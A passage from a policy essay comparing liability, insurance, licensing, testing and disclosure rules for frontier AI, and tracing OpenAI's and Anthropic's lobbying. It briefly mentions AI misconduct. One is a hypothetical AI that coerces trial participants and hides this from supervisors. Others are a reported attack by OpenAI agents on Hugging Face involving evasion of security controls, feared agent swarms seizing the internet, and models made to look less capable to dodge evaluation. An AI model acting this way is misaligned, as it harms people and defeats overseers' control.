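where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a filter would cut the chance that hackers use a model for a $1 billion attack on hospitals by one percentage point. The filter is worth $10 million, so a lab that refused to spend $2 million on it would be negligent. If the filter cost $20 million, the lab could reasonably skip it, and the hospitals would bear the loss.

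Victims may struggle to identify a precaution that an AI company should have taken. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a school-shooting victim. The family alleges that ChatGPT advised the shooter on using a gun and on when to attack. In a negligence claim, such a family has to identify something reasonable that OpenAI could have done to prevent the shooting. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, notes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that courts do not count keeping the model off the market as such a precaution.

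Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and Weil thinks they could extend it to models whose behaviour nobody can predict or control. Product liability is strict for manufacturing faults, but when someone sues over a product's design, courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals as well as attorneys general sue over harm, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

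A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions, such as publishing a safety plan and following it.

| Rule | The lab skipped a worthwhile precaution | The lab took every reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays | Does not pay |
| Strict liability | Pays | Pays |
| Safe harbour for following a published plan | Does not pay, if the plan never promised the precaution | Does not pay, if it followed the plan |

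The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois give victims no new right to sue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that only each state's attorney general can enforce them.

### Whether liability is easier on small companies

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson, who wrote the Townhall column quoted earlier, takes Amodei's silence on liability as a sign that Anthropic wants rules that hurt only its rivals. His inference depends on liability being easier on small companies than audits are. (Erickson says that Claude wrote the column with a few edits from him, which has no bearing on whether the argument is right.)

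Small companies fare better under liability than under audit requirements when the harm is an everyday one, because damages scale with a company's number of users more closely than audit fees do. If a chatbot's bad tax advice costs its users an average of $1 a year each, a lab with 100 million users would owe $100 million and a startup with 10,000 users would owe $10,000.

The risk of catastrophic harm depends much less on the number of customers, because a single terrorist with a capable model might be enough. A startup that trained such a model could face the same claim as OpenAI. Lawsuits also have fixed costs. Even a successful defense might cost $5 million, which a large lab could easily afford but a startup might not.

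Negligence law can favour established companies in another way, because courts often look at what the rest of the industry does. If the big labs all use one kind of safety test, a newcomer with a different method may have to persuade a jury that it wasn't careless.

A startup that never trained a model can also face liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill on product liability, would treat a company that deploys someone else's AI system as the system's developer if the company had made a "material and substantial change" to it. A small firm that adapted Claude for hospitals might then be liable for harm the adapted system causes.

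### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company takes too little care and does too many dangerous things, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose.

Consider two companies whose models each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing $1 billion in harm. Both are strictly liable, but one has only $50 million in assets.

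| | Most it can pay | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Company that can pay in full | $1 billion | 0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million |
| Company with $50 million | $50 million | 0.001 × $50 million = $50,000 |

The public faces the same risk from both, but the smaller company expects to pay a twentieth as much in damages. Suppose either could halve its risk by spending $40,000 a year on better tests. The larger company would buy them because it would save $500,000 a year in expected damages, but the smaller one would not, because it would save only $25,000.

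Shavell found that this problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would regard the $40,000 tests as reasonable care, the smaller company would buy them to avoid its whole expected cost of $50,000. But if the tests cost $60,000, it would skip them under either rule, even though they would prevent $500,000 of expected harm.

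This weakens the case for liability as the fair alternative to audits. Liability is easy on startups partly because it doesn't deter them much from endangering other people. A lab with billions of dollars might complain, with some justice, that a rival with few assets would lose less money for causing the same harm.

The large labs are judgment-proof too if the catastrophe is big enough. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion. A pandemic could easily do several trillion dollars of damage. Much of Anthropic's value also rests on expected future profits, which would probably disappear if Claude had helped cause a pandemic.

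### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require every developer to buy enough insurance to cover the harm it might cause. In the example above, an insurer would have to charge the smaller company $1 million a year to cover expected claims, and perhaps $1.3 million with overheads and profit. If the insurer could verify that the $40,000 tests halved the risk, it could cut the premium by about half, and even the smaller company would pay for the tests.

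Compulsory insurance therefore closes the gap between the two companies, but it also creates a cost of entry. A premium of $1.3 million would take 2.6% of the smaller company's assets every year. For Anthropic, with revenue running at $65 billion a year, it would be about 0.002% of revenue. Most of this premium, unlike an audit fee, reflects harm the company would otherwise impose on other people.

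Whether newcomers would pay a fair premium is less certain. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. An insurer might charge a startup more than an established lab simply because it knows less about the startup, or refuse to cover it.

Weil supports insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he accepts that a developer without affordable cover or enough capital of its own could not deploy its model. The insurer would then have much the same power as a licensing agency. It would have a financial reason to estimate the risk correctly, but a rejected startup could not appeal the decision as it could with a public body.

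Mark Geistfeld, a liability expert at New York University, has a broader objection to strict liability. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that it can make insurance against injury so much more expensive that it harms the people it is supposed to protect. For instance, people who already have health insurance could pay for costly cover through the price of AI products.

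### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Insurance cannot cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurers or end the legal system. Weil proposes making companies pay for such risks through punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses. Courts would add them whenever a smaller accident showed that the company had risked something far worse.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and tricks or pressures people into taking part, while hiding this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, who lose $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is

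0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. In a longer paper, Weil also suggests paying part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

Weil thinks strict liability combined with these damages would work better than detailed rules because labs understand their own models better than regulators do. A rule can make a company adopt a known precaution, but a company that expects to pay for every accident also has a reason to invent new precautions.

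Under current American law, punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that awards ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. In Weil's example, the ratio is 200 to one. He admits that these are formidable barriers, though he thinks courts or legislatures could change the rules on malice and recklessness.

Damages would also be difficult to calculate. If the jury in Weil's example had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, the punitive award would have been $200 million instead of $2 billion, and no experiment could easily show which estimate was right. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects such estimates to vary widely from court to court, and suspects that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks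 when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

The most serious limitation is that a catastrophe might come without near misses. A lab that expected no smaller accidents would have little to fear from Weil's scheme. Worse, a lab might train its models to avoid the small failures that lead to lawsuits, but leave a disaster just as likely. Weil acknowledges both possibilities, and would try to reduce the second by tying punitive damages to failures whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. He also concedes that it is hard to hold a company liable for making AI more dangerous by pushing its competitors to hurry.

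Trout would charge for the risk in advance. Developers above a compute threshold would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover uninsurable losses. The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, with payments designed to reward honest answers. One version would ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, so it couldn't lower the fee by understating its risk. But Trout notes that developers would then have a reason to use the survey to raise their competitors' fees, so he wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents.

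### Anthropic and SB 1047

Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls liability for catastrophic harm the most controversial part of California's SB 1047. Before its August amendments, the bill would have let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that broke the bill's rules even if nobody had been hurt. In July, Anthropic asked the legislature to cut back most of this enforcement before harm and focus on companies that caused catastrophes. It also wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

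The legislature accepted much of this. The final bill required reasonable care and generally allowed financial penalties only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation could not exceed 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, although the bill concerned disasters that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. A large lab would probably have worried more about ordinary lawsuits by victims.

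Anthropic's request fits Weil's view that companies know best how to make their models safe and should pay when they fail. It would also suit a company that thought a catastrophe would bankrupt it and wanted to avoid spending money on precautions. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments.

### The Illinois liability shield

In 2026 Illinois senators considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have protected labs from liability for the worst disasters. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed it and Anthropic opposed it. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or a model acting without meaningful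 human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it and issued a transparency report would be liable for a disaster only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, so carelessness would not be enough. If such a developer's carelessness helped a terrorist injure people with a chemical weapon, for example, it could be sued only if fewer than 100 people were injured.

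The conditions would have required little new from the big labs. A lab with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed. The shield would have applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A startup with a model below both thresholds would have remained fully liable, though its model would probably have been less dangerous.

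Anthropic told Munis that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261, which Munis says would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Weil called OpenAI's preferred approach "pretty indefensible".

In May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the shield. She said it had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had been "silent" on liability, which some people took as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept, because the bill required a lab to publish a protocol only if it wanted the shield. According to Transformer, the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

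OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which succeeded SB 3261 and became the state's audit law. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, confirms that both companies backed it before it passed. OpenAI lost little by giving up on SB 3444, since experts had told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows no vote on the bill before it went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. For the same reason, Anthropic gave up little by opposing the bill, although the shield would have protected Anthropic too.

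### What Anthropic's silence shows

Erickson's inference from Amodei's September essay looks weak given this record. Anthropic opposed the Illinois shield, and it had written in its June framework that complying with a federal law should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. It also wanted states to keep their statutory and common-law claims. A company trying to escape liability would probably not have taken these positions.

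But the framework's list of obligations for developers includes neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance, so victims of an AI catastrophe would usually still have to prove negligence. Support for strict liability would be stronger evidence of sincerity, especially from a lab with enough money to pay large claims. Even then, a lab that thought its models were safer than its rivals' might expect to gain from the rule, though the public would also gain if the lab was right.

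## Size thresholds, and the four instruments compared

Whether safety rules would put startups out of business, as critics often warn, depends mostly on which companies the rules exempt. A law that covers only companies with revenue above $500 million can't bankrupt a two-person startup, however much it demands. It can still burden a company with revenue of $600 million that is trying to overtake OpenAI, and that company is a bigger threat to OpenAI than the startup is.

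### Who the rules cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same test for their heaviest duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois thresholds "materially identical" to those in the other two states.

Anthropic has proposed two different tests. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) gives sums of money as example thresholds and invites startups to comment on them. The accompanying outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, also mentions computing power and performance on evaluations, but leaves open how the tests would combine. The company's June 2026 framework is more definite.

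| Law or proposal | Compute test | Money test | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Compute **and** revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | The same | Compute **and** revenue |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | The same | Compute **and** revenue |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | No figure | Revenue of about $100 million, **or** about $1 billion a year on R&D or capital spending | Left open |
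| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million, **or** over $1 billion a year on AI R&D | Compute **and** either money test |

A company is exempt if it stays below either threshold when "and" joins the two tests, but it has to stay below both when "or" joins them. The states also count all of a company's revenue, while Anthropic's 2026 test counts only revenue from AI. Four invented companies show how much these differences affect who is exempt.

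| Company | Main duties under the state laws? | Duties under Anthropic's 2026 test? |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with $50 million of AI revenue, $200 million of R&D and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No |
| New lab with no revenue, $1.5 billion of R&D and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | No | Yes |
| Challenger with $600 million of AI revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes |
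| Retailer with $20 billion of revenue, none of it from AI, $400 million of AI R&D and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No |

Anthropic's test would therefore cover some challengers that the states largely leave alone. There is a good safety reason for this, because a lab that spends $1.5 billion a year on research could build something dangerous before it sells anything. The test would have covered few newcomers when Anthropic proposed it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies covered as Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta.

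New York's legislature first passed a test that would have covered the new lab too. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that a "large developer" originally meant a company that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The later switch to a revenue test exempted labs with a lot of investment but little revenue.

### What it costs to cross a compute threshold

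Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. In an hour it performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP about $1.4 billion. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so a developer would spend considerably more in total.

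Many startups can raise $14 million for a training run, so most exemptions under Anthropic's 2026 proposal would come from the money test. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objects that 10²⁵ FLOP is only about a hundredth of what leading models use, but this matters much less if a company also needs large revenue or spending to qualify. If legislators dropped the money test, or covered any company that met either test, a startup that had spent $14 million on a training run might have to pay $20 million for an evaluation.

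The compute test matters more in the state laws, since few small companies can spend $140 million on a single training run. A lab that spent $1.4 billion trying to match the largest models would almost certainly meet Anthropic's R&D test, even with no customers, but one that matched them cheaply might escape both kinds of law.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose developers become more efficient at training by a factor of g each year. The time it takes for the computation behind a given capability to fall tenfold is

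t = ln 10 / ln g.

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, that will take about 1.3 years. The cost of the training run would fall from $140 million to $14 million even if chips got no cheaper. So within a couple of years, the compute needed to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall below a fixed threshold, though the model would be just as dangerous.

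As companies train larger models, more models will exceed the same threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will probably be unremarkable by 2030 standards. Raising the threshold would exempt their developers, but it would also exempt more small, dangerous models.

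New York's original bill dealt with part of this problem by covering some distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's answers. Mondaq gives the cut-off for these models as $5 million of computing. The bill could therefore have covered a developer that cheaply copied a frontier model's abilities. The state's final definition depends on computation alone.

A threshold based on capability would track the danger more closely. It might cover any model that can guide a beginner through making a virus, regardless of who trained it or how little the training cost. Anthropic is open to adopting such a threshold later. California's legislature recognised in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need further legislation.

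A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. From January 2027, California's technology department has to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Under the text in AGORA, it must consider whether developers can tell early whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A compute threshold does better on all three than a test of what the model can do. The department can't change the definitions itself, because the legislature removed a power to adjust them by regulation, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes.

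Capability tests can also burden the companies they are supposed to exempt, since a developer has to test its model to show that it is exempt from the rest of the regulation. A cheap screening test would reduce that burden. Suppose 200 models each take a $50,000 screening test and 10 of them need a full evaluation costing $20 million. The total is $210 million, compared with $4 billion if all 200 had the full evaluation. The screening test would have to be hard to cheat, because a developer could avoid the $20 million evaluation by making its model look less capable.

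Even a cheap and accurate test wouldn't remove the conflict between safety and competition. If 20 people match Claude's most dangerous abilities for $14 million, a capability threshold puts them under the same rules as Anthropic. Exempting them would help competition, but it would also exempt a model as dangerous as the ones the law was meant to control.

### Companies near the line

A threshold creates a growth cliff if a small increase in revenue brings a large increase in duties. For example, a company might make a 10% profit before compliance costs and owe $20 million a year in those costs once its revenue exceeds $500 million. At revenue of $490 million, it would earn $49 million. At $510 million, it would earn only $31 million, and it wouldn't earn $49 million again until its revenue reached $690 million.

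Companies do respond to such thresholds. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found an unusually large number of French companies just below 50 employees, where many labour rules begin. The effect on a successful AI lab would probably be small. Anthropic's revenue rate grew about ninefold in ten months, and a company growing that fast would go from $490 million to $690 million in less than two months. A slower-growing developer would have more reason to stay below the threshold.

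Legislators can make the jump in duties at a size threshold less abrupt. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, which gives companies some warning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) also gives a company 90 days after it first qualifies as large before the audit duty begins. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would add a separate tier of duties for companies with revenue above $5 billion and heavy AI spending, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by amuse on X.

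A startup can also cross the revenue threshold by being bought. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. California and Illinois do the same. If Microsoft bought a startup that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the startup would become a large developer even if it had no sales. Without this rule, a big company could avoid its duties by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. The scope provisions in Anthropic's 2026 framework don't mention affiliates, so legislators who used them would have to add the rule themselves.

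The cliff may still encourage startups to sell. A startup about to face compliance costs of $20 million a year might add only $2 million a year to the costs of a large lab that already employs lawyers and auditors. The startup would then be worth $18 million a year more to the lab than on its own. Such sales would concentrate the industry even if the law drove no one out of business.

### Duties that arrive by contract

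CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the California and New York laws place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have bound auditors and the companies that supply computing power. A small company that builds on someone else's model may still be affected by these rules through its contract with the developer. A lab that has 72 hours to report an incident will want its customers to report problems sooner, perhaps within 24 hours. A ten-person company that sells a medical assistant based on Claude might then need someone on call every weekend.

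The law firm Baker Botts predicts that safety testing, incident reporting and security practices will shape future contracts with AI suppliers. Tam's *United States*, a guide for developers and their business partners, recommends checking existing contracts for such duties. Most of these partners don't compete with frontier labs to train models, but some compete with the labs' own applications, such as coding tools. A lab could use the law as an excuse for contract terms it wanted for other reasons.

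Anthropic's framework would also affect some smaller organisations directly. Anyone with privileged access to a model, such as a version without safeguards, would need security to match. That is sensible for a dangerous model, but a small evaluator might find it expensive. The framework would create channels for large labs to tell each other about distillation attacks, which would help them catch people who copy their models. But a startup wrongly accused of distillation could lose access to every leading model.

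### Licensing, testing, disclosure and liability side by side

The table compares the four instruments in their usual forms, before any exemption for small companies.

| | Licensing | Mandatory testing | Disclosure | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost structure | Mostly fixed, plus lost sales during delays | Mostly fixed for each model | Fixed, but fairly small | Damages grow with the harm, but a lawsuit has fixed costs |
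| Power to refuse entry | Yes | Only if a company must pass before release | Usually none | None, unless insurance is compulsory |
| Regulator's discretion | High | Moderate, and higher if standards are vague | Low | Low, because courts decide after the harm |
| Effect on open weights | Can end publication if the conditions require control of copies | Heavy if models must pass without safeguards | Light | Heavy if publishers answer for modified copies |
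| Restraint on incumbents | Strong, because an agency can stop a product | Moderate, or strong if failure blocks release | Weak, though it makes promises harder to break | Strong for strict liability, weaker for negligence |

Of the four instruments, licensing probably entrenches incumbents the most, followed by testing, liability and disclosure. This ranking is based on reasoning about costs and powers, since nobody has tried all four on frontier labs and measured the results. Licensing ranks first because it combines high fixed costs with an official's power to refuse permission. Testing also has high fixed costs, but it doesn't have to give an official that power.

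The comparison between liability and disclosure is closer. Liability puts little burden on startups with too few assets to pay a judgment, but one lawsuit could still ruin a medium-sized challenger or a publisher of open weights. A disclosure law like those in the three states would probably cost either one less than 1% of revenue.

A good exemption could reverse the order, so that a licence entrenched the leaders less than a disclosure law that every developer had to obey. For example, a licence required only of companies with revenue above $5 billion would delay OpenAI and Anthropic while smaller rivals released their models freely. The effect would last at least until a rival's revenue approached $5 billion.

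The order of the list also depends on other details. Testing would move down if the government paid for it and models behind the frontier needed only a quick screening. It would move above licensing if companies had to pass tests run by one of a few overbooked evaluators and the licensing agency had enough staff to answer every application within 30 days. Liability would move up if developers had to buy insurance and insurers refused to cover newcomers.

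Disclosure is the hardest instrument to turn into a barrier, but New York's law shows how it might become one. A large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists little more than addresses, major owners and contact details, and the developer renews it every two years. The filing would become a licence if a later legislature let officials reject a statement because they disliked the company's safety plan.

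## What the frontier labs have backed and opposed since 2023

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both told the US Senate that the government should oversee powerful models. Their companies then took opposite sides on several important bills, but their positions moved closer in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from public letters and speeches. Private lobbying usually becomes public only through leaks, lawsuits or freedom-of-information requests, so every lab has probably been less consistent than it looks.

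### OpenAI before 2026

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked senators to license powerful models, Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. His report used documents that *Time* had obtained from the European Commission. In a paper dated September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not automatically class general-purpose models as high-risk.

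This is compatible with what Altman told the Senate, though critics cite it as proof that he didn't mean what he said there. He proposed licences only for models above a certain level of ability, and few people thought GPT-3 was dangerous. His conduct after the hearing is harder to defend. Eight days later, in London, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, and he withdrew the threat within days.

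OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024 to oppose SB 1047. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should deal with the national-security risks of AI. But in its March 2025 proposals to the Trump administration, OpenAI called for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would also shield companies from state AI laws. This suggests that OpenAI did not want binding federal rules.

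That August, as California considered SB 53, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom to accept other regimes in place of the state's own. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* proposed that a developer count as compliant once it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models' national-security abilities.

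Lehane said he wanted to avoid duplication, and the European code overlaps with much of SB 53. The federal agreement was a much poorer substitute because it was voluntary and covered a narrow set of tests, whereas SB 53 makes labs publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. The final law contains a far narrower version of Lehane's idea that lets California accept federal rules on reporting incidents if they are at least as strict as its own.

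Lehane also wanted California to exempt small developers, though the proposals in his letter would have spared OpenAI too. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large firms can absorb the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot". Sacks uses the same argument against Anthropic.

In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for, among other things, his messages about the bill. OpenAI had issued the subpoena as part of its court battle with Musk. Kwon replied that the company had legitimate questions about whether Musk was funding its critics. That would justify asking who funded Encode, but it hardly explains why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53.

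### OpenAI's reversal on SB 53

In September 2026, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". According to The Next Web, OpenAI did not support the bill until after Newsom signed it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company had lobbied against it, and Calvin called OpenAI's version of events "a little funny".

By then OpenAI wanted a stricter law. On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. They would also need stronger defences to stop models from evading security controls inside the lab. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major lab to ask for changes to the law.

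These duties would cost money. OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned in the same article that such costs could become a "moat" around OpenAI, though he thought the protections might be necessary anyway. If the new duties used SB 53's revenue threshold, they would exempt startups but still apply to a challenger with revenue just above the threshold.

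OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, when there was little time to change the law, so it risked less than it would have by asking in January. But the request drew attention to a gap in the law that OpenAI's own accident had exposed. Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

Lehane went further on 9 September, calling for mandatory federal rules based on what models can do. They would include independent assessments, incident reporting and common standards for when development should slow or stop. This was a large change from May 2025, when Altman called government approval before release "disastrous". But Lehane did not commit OpenAI to any particular federal bill, saying only that it expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

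He was more specific about California, where he endorsed four bills.

| Bill | What it regulates | Burden on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Independent verification organizations | None unless OpenAI hires one |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | Indirect, through the auditors it uses |
| SB 1119 | Companion chatbots for children and teenagers | Direct, including risk assessments and audits |
| AB 1864 | Companies that make synthetic DNA or the machines for it | Little or none |

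The legislature had already passed all four and was sending them to Newsom. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. By then, its support could influence only whether Newsom signed the bills.

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules while Congress is deadlocked and Congress later turns those rules into a national standard. Calvin remarked that this "seems kinda like normal federalism". The strategy is a reversal for OpenAI, which had warned a year earlier that state laws could slow innovation without improving safety. It also suits OpenAI's preference for the same law in every state, although Lehane says that harmonised rules should still be able to get stricter.

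### Anthropic from 2023 to June 2026

Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, two months after Altman. Amodei (2023) urged senators to make policy for where the technology would be in two to three years, and recommended requiring new models to pass safety tests, including some by outsiders, before release. Anthropic returned to its chief executive's recommendation in June 2026, when it called for mandatory testing.

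In between, Anthropic asked for much less. In its first letter on SB 1047, in July 2024, the company sought to limit penalties before harm occurred and to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models. In its second letter, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "not certain" of this. That letter had the same date as Kwon's letter opposing the bill. Anthropic published both of its letters, so anyone could compare what it had asked for with what the legislature changed. It was more open than OpenAI was with its European paper, though that openness doesn't make its lobbying public-spirited.

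Anthropic took a clearer stand against the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei attacked it in the *New York Times* in June 2025, after the House of Representatives had passed it, and wanted a federal transparency standard instead. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* describes this as one of several public fights. The episode is some of the best evidence in Anthropic's favour if the test is whether a company supports regulation while the outcome is still open. A moratorium would have saved the company compliance costs, and opposing it put Anthropic in conflict with the White House.

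Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is also good evidence, but weaker. Anthropic announced it on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature's final vote. By then the bill no longer required independent audits.

Anthropic's account of its support for New York's RAISE Act omits Jack Clark's public criticism of the original bill. In the June 2026 essay, Amodei says that the company supported transparency legislation, "helping to pass" laws including RAISE. But in June 2025, when the New York legislature was passing the bill, Clark said that Anthropic had taken no official position, that key definitions were unclear, and that large fines for technical violations could endanger small companies. Anthropic supported the act by the time the governor signed it in December, after she had negotiated changes to it. The omission is similar to OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53, but milder.

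Amodei has explained the years of asking only for transparency by saying that the risks were still unclear. That doesn't fit easily with his advice to senators in 2023 to legislate two to three years ahead. He can reply that one can favour testing in principle and still think a particular bill would test for the wrong things.

The politics had also changed by June 2026, with Trump having issued an executive order that gave the government a larger role in AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted to go beyond the order with mandatory tests. The order did not give the government the blocking power that Anthropic proposed, and Congress was not close to creating one. This counts against the view that Anthropic asks only for what is politically achievable, though the order itself gives that view some support.

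Some details of the June framework were milder than existing law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would have 15 days to report serious incidents. That matches California's usual deadline, but New York and Illinois had set theirs at 72 hours. Anthropic held at the time that Congress could override state laws on the same subject if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. Such a law could have freed companies from the shorter deadlines.

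### The essays on pacing the frontier

In the first week of June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasts this with a report published the same week, in which OpenAI said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone". Neither company offered to slow down by itself, so the two positions were closer than they sounded.

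More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said in late July that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with the White House. OpenAI's role makes the petition less independent of the signatories' employers than it first appears, though it still shows that many employees were worried.

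In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for taking up the idea in September. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He rejected the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

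His plan had three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that agreeing to let outsiders watch the company is different from slowing down.

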